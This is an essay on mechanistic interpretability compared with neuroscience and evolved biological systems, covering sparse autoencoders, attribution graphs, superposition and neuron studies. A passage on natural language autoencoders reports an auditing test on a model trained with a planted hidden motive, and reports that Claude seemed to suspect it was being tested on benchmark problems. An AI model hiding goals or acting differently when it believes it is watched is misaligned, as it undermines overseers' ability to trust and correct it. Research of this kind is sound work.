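Researchers who study neural networks have never had to wait for better instruments to observe them, so their progress is a fairly direct test of how much time full access saves. Between 2020 and 2026 they explained several small computations within months, whereas biologists needed 48 years to find the wiring for direction selectivity in the retina. But they have not explained a whole language model, or even some networks with a few hundred weights.

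### Olah's six advantages

In March 2021, Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* listed six advantages that interpretability has over neuroscience. The network that researchers knew best at the time was InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, and two of the six advantages work much better for images than for text.

Weight sharing reduces the number of neurons that researchers have to understand. InceptionV1, for example, uses the same weights to detect a curve at every position in a picture. If the grid of positions is 112 by 112, the network has 12,544 units with identical weights, and understanding one is enough to understand them all. Olah says weight sharing often reduces the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision, while V1, the first area of the human cortex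 to process images, has about 150 million neurons.

Language models also share weights, applying the same ones to every word of a text, but they still have far too many distinct neurons for a person to study one by one. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons of the kind that Arora and colleagues traced. At an hour per neuron, one person working full time could study 1,000 in about six months, but would need about 230 years to study all of Llama's.

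The other advantage is feature visualization, in which researchers start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to make a neuron more active:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $a$ is the neuron's activation, and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect a dog's whole head, or only ears or fur. Photographs alone cannot settle which, because those that show a dog's ears usually show the rest of the dog too. If the adjusted image ends up containing just an ear, the neuron probably needs only an ear.

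This works because a pixel can be made slightly brighter, whereas one word can't be changed gradually into another. Trying every text is also impractical, because Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 words and word pieces allows roughly $10^{51}$ texts ten pieces long. Researchers who study language models therefore often collect existing texts that strongly activate a neuron, which leaves them with the same problem of correlation as with the photographs.

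The other four advantages mostly still hold: researchers can record every neuron without noise, read every weight, make exact changes, and study the same network as their colleagues. For instance, Olah and collaborators all knew that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and they could build on thousands of such findings. With language models, outsiders have these advantages only if the developer publishes the weights. Anthropic (2025) released its circuit-tracing tools for use on popular open models but keeps Claude's weights private.

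Knowing the weights also helps less than it might seem to, because interpretability researchers still have to work out how to divide a network's activations into pieces that make sense separately. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) makes this point by extending the comparison with a compiled program. A programmer has to work out which parts of memory belong to a variable before they can say what it means.

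### Silencing one neuron

Researchers in both fields can switch off a single neuron to see what changes. In the worm, they can kill the cell with a laser. They usually do this in a young larva and test the worm as an adult.

| | Worm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A trained person's time, and a microscope with a laser | Far less than a cent of computing |
| Time | Two or three days | About a hundredth of a second for a short prompt |
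| Noise | Worms vary, so researchers have to compare groups | Almost none, apart from tiny rounding differences |
| Repeatability | Nobody can restore the dead cell, and the next worm has slightly different wiring | Anyone with the weights can undo the change and repeat it |

Biologists who alter a cell with light, instead of killing it with a laser, can reverse the change within seconds. But they first have to breed suitable worms, and Randi and colleagues found that the results are still noisy.

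The figures for the language model are rough estimates for Llama 3.1 8B on one modern graphics processor. At that speed, a researcher could silence each neuron in turn, for one prompt, in about 76 minutes. Silencing every pair would take about 33 years, so fast experiments do not remove the problem of redundancy, which also misled the designers of the minimal cell. Researchers still need a good idea of which combinations to try.

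Researchers who turn off a neuron also have to choose what value to give it. Suppose its activation is normally about 5 and rises to 5.2 when a text mentions Texas. Setting it to zero may disrupt many computations that rely on the usual 5, while setting it to its average removes only the extra 0.2 that carries the information about Texas. Two teams that chose different values could therefore disagree about how much the neuron matters, even if both ran their experiments correctly.

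### Early successes in small systems

Three of the field's best-known early results show what researchers could do with this kind of access:

| Result | Size of the network | Time taken | What researchers explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors in InceptionV1 (2020–2021) | About 7 million weights | About 10 months from the project's first article | One family of neurons, well enough to write a replacement by hand |
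| Modular addition (2022) | About 226,000 weights | About 7 months after others published the puzzle | The main algorithm for the network's only task |
| Indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small (2022) | 124 million weights | 3 years and 9 months after the model's release | How the model completes one type of sentence |

Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock, on which four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network represents each number $a$ as an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combines the two inputs using a formula from school trigonometry:

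$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Together with the matching formula for the sine, this lets the network give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible value. With $k = 1$, however, the answers on either side score about 0.998, so the correct answer barely stands out. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of $k$. The correct answer scores 1 for all of them, while a wrong answer that scores high for one value usually scores lower for another.

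This was probably the closest anyone had come to fully explaining a trained network of that size, but the network was unusually easy to explain. It had only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers could try them all, and they already understood the mathematics. Even so, it took until late 2024 for others to explain in detail how the middle-layer units of a similar network do their part of the calculation.

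GPT-2 was harder because it had learned from ordinary text. When it completes the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress "John", and others copy the remaining name. The researchers found 26 such heads among the model's 144, and these reproduced 87 percent of its preference for the right name. The work explained how GPT-2 completes one narrow kind of sentence out of the many it can complete.

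These times are much shorter than the 48 years for the retina. Selection explains some of the difference, since neural network researchers chose problems they thought they could solve, and we hear less about the ones they abandoned. But biologists also chose direction selectivity partly because it looked tractable. Access probably does eliminate most of the time needed to understand a single well-defined computation.

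### Sparse autoencoders

Larger language models seemed to need a way of separating the features that overlap in their neurons. In October 2023, Anthropic reported promising results from a sparse autoencoder on a model with a single layer. By May 2024, it had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and the more than 30 million features that Amodei later mentioned. A simple version turns a model's activations $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, uses these to make a copy $\hat{x}$ of the original, and learns by minimizing

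$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where no $f_i$ is negative. The first part penalizes an inaccurate copy and the second penalizes features for being active. A larger $\lambda$ produces shorter descriptions, which are easier to read, but they leave out more of what the model was doing.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the autoencoder's copy usually made it predict text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often missed this because they reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. Raising a model's prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0, because getting from 2.0 down to 1.5 takes far more training. Nanda replied that converting the damage into computing power precisely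 is hard, but he agreed with the general point. He guessed that autoencoders could still be useful despite their errors.

That guess needed practical tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that his team at Google DeepMind learned little from its first six months on sparse autoencoders in 2024, before it began such tests. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the team's progress report, whose title mentions "negative results" on practical tasks and a decision to give the research lower priority.

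About 17 months passed between Anthropic's first results and that report. Researchers had perfect recordings throughout, but they spent the time on a way of dividing up the activations that proved less useful than they had hoped. Still, biologists often take much longer to discover that a method is disappointing, and having experiments that were easy to run surely helped these researchers find out sooner.

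### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, five months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues published their study of the Dallas circuit and many others in that model. They used attribution graphs, which show the features that contribute to an answer and how strongly each affects the others. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but the substitute network the researchers built to imitate Haiku had 30 million features.

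In their study of poetry, the researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally with "habit". It had apparently selected the rhyme in advance and written towards it.

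*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. Perhaps the model doesn't always plan, or the substitute network used to find features lacked some of the necessary ones. The researchers could not tell which, even with every activation recorded. Retina researchers had a similar problem before they could record from the right cells, but better recording would not help here.

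Where the substitute network differs from the original, the researchers fill the gap in the graph with an "error node" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control what earlier words the model draws information from, without explaining how the model computes them. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* tests the method on simple behaviors of an 18-layer model.

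Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that intervening on the original model is only a partial check. They sometimes hold the early layers at chosen values during an experiment, which guarantees some of the predicted effects in those layers, so they trust changes to the model's final output most. They also labeled and grouped the features before running these experiments, which made it harder to adjust an explanation to fit the results.

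Even on the quarter or so of prompts where the method worked well, it captured only a fraction of the mechanism. Anthropic estimated that each prompt took a few hours of work, for prompts of only tens of words. People spend most of that time interpreting the graph, which is harder than computing it. If 30 words take three hours and the effort grows in proportion to length, 3,000 words of a model's reasoning would take 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work.

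One reason is that the model usually does several things at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes to the answer, like the shortcut in the Dallas example, in almost every prompt they examined. They called "massive complexity" their most consistent finding. They thought the method would very likely miss an important computation, so failing to find a problem would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

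### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic reduced the labor of reading activations in May 2026 with a method that describes them in ordinary English. Researchers take an activation $h$, here a long list of numbers from one point in the model. They train one copy of the model, the verbalizer $V$, to describe it in words, and another, the reconstructor $R$, to recover the numbers from the description alone. In simplified form, training tries to minimize

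$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

A description that omits something important makes it hard to recover the original numbers. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training does not explicitly reward the descriptions for being true or readable, so the two copies could conceivably do well with text that misleads a human reader. Even so, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models tested, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

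Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the paper's new tool, and in less than 3 percent without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. That is a big improvement, but most attempts still failed, and real motives may be less neat than planted ones.

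The tool was quick enough to use on Opus 4.6 before its release. The model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the tool's descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of problems in a popular programming benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of the ordinary conversations examined. Nobody has an independent record of what Claude suspected, so these percentages could be wrong. The large difference suggests the tool detects something real, although benchmark problems differ from ordinary conversations in many other ways.

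The descriptions are sometimes false. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from a text that did not contain it. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by reading the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

The tool also takes a lot of compute to use, because it writes hundreds of words or pieces of words for each activation. At 300 per activation, describing one activation for each of 10,000 texts would mean writing three million. The descriptions cover what information is present, but not how the weights produced it. They are much easier to read than attribution graphs but explain less of the mechanism.

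### Plausible explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many small regions that some passed by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI researchers have the same problem. They cite studies in which popular methods, including sparse autoencoders and even causal tests, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such networks have not learned anything, so any explanation of what they learned must be wrong.

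Easy-to-run experiments can make this worse. If a test wrongly flags one neuron in a thousand, a researcher who runs it on all 458,752 neurons in Llama will get about 459 false discoveries, some of which will probably look interesting. But full access also makes it easy to check for this problem, because researchers can run the same analysis on a network with random weights and see whether it produces as many findings. Biologists can't as easily get an untrained brain with the same parts.

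Comparing a trained network with a random one catches only some mistakes. Méloux and colleagues also worry about identifiability, meaning whether the data could ever single out one explanation. The comparison does not help researchers choose between two accounts of a circuit that both fit every experiment so far.

### The bottleneck that remains

Full access has removed the wait for instruments and most of the cost of each experiment. Researchers still have to find the right parts to study, work out what those parts do together, and check that their explanation is true. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) concludes that most current research addresses only fragments of the larger goal of reverse engineering a network.

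Size is not the only reason, since even some tiny networks are not fully understood. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 weights, and it had failed to fully understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. ARC's standard is stricter than the one people usually apply to modular addition, because it requires an explanation good enough to estimate a network's accuracy from the weights, without simply testing the network on many examples. Researchers can already see every weight in these networks, so lack of access is clearly not what keeps them from meeting that standard.

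Researchers could measure the value of access by giving two equally skilled teams the same trained network. One team would have full access, while the other would work more like retina researchers, with noisy recordings from 1 percent of the units, no weights, and one intervention a day. If the first team explained the network in a month and the second was still stuck after two years, lack of access would be the main obstacle for networks of that kind. If both were stuck, better data would not have been enough. The teams would need to repeat the experiment on networks of several sizes, because the result for 32 weights could easily differ from the result for eight billion.

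## Whether trained networks are as tangled as evolved systems

Researchers can see every weight in ARC's tiny networks and still struggle to explain some of them, perhaps because the parts don't have separate jobs. Many people expect large networks to be at least as hard to explain, since training, like evolution, rewards whatever works, understandable or not. But evolved systems vary a lot in how tangled they are, and some are surprisingly orderly.

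### Repeated patterns and modules

In 2002, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute studied which genes of *E. coli* control which others. They compared the real network, which had 519 connections, with randomized versions in which every gene kept the same number of connections. One pattern, the feed-forward loop, appeared 40 times in the real network but only about seven times in a typical randomized one. The group called such unusually common patterns network motifs.

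In a feed-forward loop, protein X switches on the genes for Y and Z, and Y also helps to switch on Z. Suppose the cell makes Z only when it has both X and Y. After X appears, the amount of Y rises according to

$$Y(t) = Y_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which the cell loses Y. If Z needs half the maximum amount of Y, the cell starts making Z after a delay of $(\ln 2)/\alpha$. A growing cell loses a stable protein mainly by dilution, so if the cells divide every 30 minutes, the delay is also 30 minutes. A ten-minute burst of X therefore produces no Z. But when X disappears, the cell stops making Z immediately.

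Alon's group confirmed this in 2003 with the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. The genes switched on about 20 minutes late when cyclic AMP appeared, but switched off without delay. The lac operon, which has no such loop, showed no similar delay.

A biologist who finds the same loop elsewhere can make a good first guess about its function. The guess could be wrong because the wiring diagram doesn't show whether Z needs both X and Y or just one of them. The loop delays switching on if Z needs both, and switching off if it needs just one.

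Evolution can also produce modules, groups of parts that work mostly independently of the rest. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Alon simulated the evolution of circuits built from simple logic gates. In one task, a circuit with four inputs had to detect when the first two differed from each other and the last two also differed. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution usually produced circuits that were hard to divide into parts. They then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a similar one, in which at least one pair had to differ. The circuits now evolved one module for each pair and another to combine the answers, so they could adapt to a new goal by changing only the last module. When the goal stopped changing, the modules tended to disappear.

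Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, found a version of this process simple enough to solve mathematically, which helps explain why changing goals can also speed up evolution. But changing goals do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a simulation in which modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half the target alternated. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, modularity increased more when the networks had few connections or when the researcher disturbed their starting states. Modules may also bring no advantage. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* mentions that they may be a side effect of other processes, such as accidental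 gene duplication.

### An evolved chip and a lobster's stomach

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip that software could rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a signal of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. A program tested 50 designs at a time and bred new ones from the best. After several thousand generations, it produced a circuit that worked almost perfectly. The circuit used a corner of the chip with only 100 cells and had no clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure time.

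Thompson found that many of the cells were unnecessary, but a few cells with no path of connections to the output still mattered. They presumably influenced their neighbors through some physical effect that designers try to avoid. The circuit also worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained only part of how it worked.

Neural networks avoid this problem because they run as arithmetic. Apart from tiny rounding errors, one unit can affect another only through operations and weights that researchers can read. They can still have the next problem, which is that very different settings can produce the same behavior.

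In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs, varying the properties of the neurons and the strengths of their connections. About 450,000 versions, or 2 percent, produced a realistic rhythm, and some of these had very different settings from one another. Some of the same properties also vary severalfold between real crabs.

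This can mislead biologists who average measurements from several animals. If one animal's circuit multiplies a signal by 1 and then by 6, and another's multiplies it by 6 and then by 1, both multiply it by 6 overall. But a circuit with the average settings, 3.5 and 3.5, would multiply it by 12.25. Interpretability researchers don't need to average, because they can measure every weight in a single network.

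### What training does differently

Evolution tries out random changes and keeps those that help. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, instead calculates how a small change in each weight $w$ would affect the error $L$, then adjusts all the weights together:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

It isn't obvious whether training leads to tidier networks. Because all the weights change at once, each part can come to depend on the details of many others. But a language model's training text repeats the same small problems in new combinations, somewhat like Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. A model that has to complete some sentences about Dallas and others about Oakland can reuse what it has learned about naming state capitals.

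*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) explores a theory in which circuits compete during training as organisms do in evolution. It concludes that the theory's predictions depend heavily on what counts as a circuit, which researchers have not yet defined clearly. This makes it hard to use the theory to settle whether trained networks are as tangled as evolved systems.

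The history of brain research gives some grounds for optimism. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrical stimulation of certain brain regions was rewarding to rats. Their electrodes were far larger than a neuron, and they could not copy a brain or rerun it with different inputs. If people could learn this much about an evolved system with such crude tools, a capable system can be readable, and engineers could perhaps make networks easier to read than brains, starting by avoiding training methods that spread information across neurons. Dropout, for example, switches off random neurons during training. If it switches off 10 percent at a time, a concept that depends on one neuron is missing 10 percent of the time. If any of three neurons can represent the concept, it is missing only 0.1 percent of the time, so dropout may lead networks to represent it with three.

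But Olds and Milner found a way to control behavior, and nobody could have used it to explain how a rat finds its way through a maze. We also hear more about successful brain experiments than failed ones, so the comparison probably makes brains look more readable than they are.

*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the blogger 1a3orn, makes a different argument for optimism, which is that neural networks are much easier to follow than brains, the main alternative known to produce general intelligence. A network's calculations on matrices, or blocks of numbers, run in a fixed order, whereas living cells signal at irregular times. 1a3orn adds that the difficulty of understanding AI may come mostly from what a network has to learn, rather than from the huge matrices that people often blame. Handwritten rules for recognizing dogs in any photograph would also be long and messy.

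Brains have one advantage at a larger scale, because regions such as the substantia nigra, which helps control movement, are in about the same place and do similar jobs in different people and even different species. Training doesn't fix the location of each function in a neural network as firmly.

### Why a brain might use one neuron for one thing

Limits on energy may also make brains easier to understand. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that the simple facts that firing uses energy and that a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate explain much of what single neurons do.

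Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, $x$ and $y$, that each vary evenly between −1 and 1. If one neuron fires at a rate of $x+1$ and the other at $y+1$, neither rate is ever negative, and their average total is 2. The neurons could instead represent the mixtures $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x-y)/\sqrt{2}$, which contain the same information. But each mixture can fall to about −1.41, so each neuron has to add 1.41, and the average total rises to 2.83. The brain therefore saves energy by giving each neuron one quantity.

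This works only because $x$ and $y$ are sometimes extreme at the same time. If the point $(x,y)$ always stayed inside a circle, mixing the two would be no less efficient than keeping them separate. Whittington and Dorrell therefore expect separate neurons for some kinds of input and mixed neurons for others.

They also point out that a penalty on large weights can remove the sort of ambiguity that Prinz and colleagues found, at least in simple linear networks. For example, many pairs of positive weights multiply to 6, but if training minimizes the sum of their squares, only one pair is optimal. The sum is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and reaches its minimum of 12 when both weights are $\sqrt{6}$.

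Developers often penalize large weights but not usually activity, and neurons in many current language models can have negative activations. So the energy argument applies only partly to these models. Whittington and Dorrell say their view of the brain is "a long way from substantiated", especially for vision, where researchers often don't know what the brain needs to compute.

### Three features in two neurons

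Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, would strongly favor mixing features. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features are rarely present together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this in small networks.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

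On a graph, these are three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the number in that feature's row, adds the results, and turns any negative total into zero. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network recovers A perfectly. If A and B are both present, their totals are only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the activations cancel and the network detects nothing.

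Suppose each feature is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. When one is present, there is only about a 1 percent chance that the input contains more than one, so the network can represent an extra feature with only occasional mistakes. But both neurons are now polysemantic, because neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 responds to B and C.

Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, web requests and Korean text, among other things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists possible causes of such behavior besides superposition, so the neuron alone is not proof of superposition. In the mixtures of $x$ and $y$, for example, both neurons respond to both quantities, but there are only as many quantities as neurons, and a researcher could separate the quantities with a little algebra.

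### The case for readable neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had mistaken ordinary problems for superposition. When people first studied the image network InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements, and found 99 to 100 percent of those neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the cause, we would expect neurons in the smaller networks to respond to unrelated things.

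Cammarata also reexamined a famous example he and Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. He now reports that no later neurons read the combination back, although researchers had assumed they did. Many other strange combinations seem to come from neurons that gradually extend what they respond to. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

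Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate "poles". He estimated that about 90 percent of poles had one main job and another 7 percent had two related jobs, while 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Better models and tools may explain some of the increase, but the new figures also depend on judgments about how weak an activation can be and still count, and about what makes up one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as having one job or several.

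Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in November, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word). When they set all but the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, so most of the weak activations made little difference.

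They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in words. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because even a vague description can be enough to rule out random text. Suppose a neuron fires at case numbers in court judgments. Someone told only that it fires at legal text could easily distinguish those passages from random ones, but might do badly if every passage came from a court judgment.

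In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and then simulated it, replacing its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. If switching off the neuron added 10 units of error and the best possible replacement could remove 8, the description would remove about 5.8. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions contain a lot of real information, although Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are still polysemantic.

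Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to text about password cracking and to text about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if one looks only at what makes it fire.

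Shone and Dunlap read these contributions using a method that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions, so the finding is compatible with some polysemanticity.

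### The replies

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues had found also appears in other models. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each one, it measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token to hold the increase in error to the same 2.9 percent. These are the results for ordinary models without experts:

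| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold, to 286,000. At one second per neuron, reading them all for a single token would take about 79 hours.

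In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron may look specialized for computer code only because the router sends it nothing else. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from this routing. It did not test for this effect in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It did find that their rule keeps about 18 percent of that model's active neurons when an always-on expert is included. When all the neurons were ranked together, 12 percent were enough.

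This is good evidence that sparse activity does not make a large model's computation small. It doesn't refute the claim that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, because the study did not label any neurons. inneratom-ai plans to label them next. The 286,000 neurons also cover nearly everything Gemma does with a token, whereas Arora and colleagues found that roughly 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement.

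testingthewaters asked what texts the Goodfire researchers had used. Developers want interpretability partly to warn them about behavior they have never seen, so explanations that work on familiar text may not help much. The post suggests testing the methods on random words, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, attempts to bypass its safety training, and the instructions developers give it. It also proposes a simple minimum standard, which is that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than the prompt does.

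This objection seems more serious than the one about the number of neurons. Researchers can use AI agents to describe hundreds of thousands of neurons, but more agents will not help if the descriptions fail on the texts that matter.

### From readable neurons to explained behavior

Even accurate descriptions of every neuron may not explain a decision. Suppose a model refuses a request if the contributions of four neurons add up to more than zero. The neuron for danger contributes 3, the one for chemistry 1, the one for a student asking −2, and the one for politeness −1. The total is 1, so the model refuses. If the student neuron contributed −4 instead, the total would be −1 and the model would help, even though the description of each neuron would be the same.

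Researchers can find such numbers by reading the weights, but some weights are misleading. In the example of three features in two neurons, a later unit that detects A also receives −0.5 when B is present. Someone reading the weights might conclude that B is supposed to inhibit this unit, though the connection is only a by-product of fitting the features into too few neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls useless or harmful connections of this kind interference weights. They can occur even if researchers have identified every feature correctly, because the features still share a limited channel between layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found many apparent connections between features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

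Neurons may also be too small a unit for many explanations. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that models reuse particular combinations of neurons for related concepts, and that these combinations steered models better than sparse autoencoder features did. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could at least interpret them individually. The neuron studies do not directly explain attention heads.

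Readable neurons are already useful for some purposes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text, where they usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in altered models. None of these uses requires a full explanation of how the model reaches a decision.

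It therefore seems likely that individual neurons are less tangled than researchers thought in 2022, but they could still be as tangled with one another as Hendrycks and Hiscott fear.

### A test that could settle it

Researchers could write descriptions of a language model's neurons and the connections between them, then stop revising the descriptions. Another team would write new prompts, including the unusual kinds testingthewaters suggests, and choose neurons to switch off or change. The first team would use the descriptions to predict the model's answers without running it. A third team would make the same predictions from the prompts and the list of changes alone, to test whether the descriptions helped.

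The test would also need a version with randomly mixed neurons, like the mixtures of $x$ and $y$. Mixing keeps all the information, but the result should be harder to interpret if the original neurons are special. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing explanations against explicit alternatives for similar reasons. Researchers should also repeat the whole test on a network with random weights.

Suppose people who see only the prompts and the changes predict 70 percent of the answers correctly, while people who also have the neuron descriptions predict 90 percent, even on the unusual prompts. If descriptions of mixed neurons didn't help in this way, and the result held in models of several sizes, it would be hard to argue that trained networks are too tangled to explain by their parts. If the neuron descriptions helped only on familiar text, researchers would have found readable parts but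 would still have most of the explaining left to do.

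## Whether findings carry over: conservation across species and universality across networks

Even a complete explanation of one language model would soon be out of date unless much of it also applied to later models. What biologists learn from yeast, worms or flies is often true of people too, because we inherited many of the same genes from common ancestors. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so researchers need some other reason to expect them to be alike.

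### A human gene in yeast

Conservation means that different species have kept genes, cell types or circuits inherited from a common ancestor. One famous example is *cdc2*, a gene that Paul Nurse found controls when fission yeast cells divide. Some yeast mutants have a version of the gene that works in cool conditions but fails in warm ones. In 1987, Melanie Lee and Nurse put copies of many human genes into such mutants and raised the temperature. A few cells kept dividing, because each had received a human gene that could do the job of the broken one. The human and yeast proteins have about 63 percent of their amino acids in common, although humans and yeast last shared an ancestor roughly a billion years ago.

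The protein attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, which sets off cell division. It works only when joined to a cyclin, a protein that builds up before a cell divides and breaks down afterwards. Tim Hunt had discovered cyclins in sea urchin eggs, so biologists worked out how human cells time their division largely by studying yeast and sea urchins. Doctors now treat some breast cancers with drugs that block closely related human enzymes.

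### The same neurons with different wiring

Species can inherit the same parts but have them connected differently. *What makes a killer?* (Bradford and Kogan, 2025) describes a comparison of *C. elegans* with *Pristionchus pacificus*, a worm that looks almost identical but hunts other worms. The two lineages separated more than 100 million years ago. Steven Cook and Christine Kalinski in Oliver Hobert's laboratory mapped the wiring of *Pristionchus* and found that its neurons were very similar to those of *C. elegans*.

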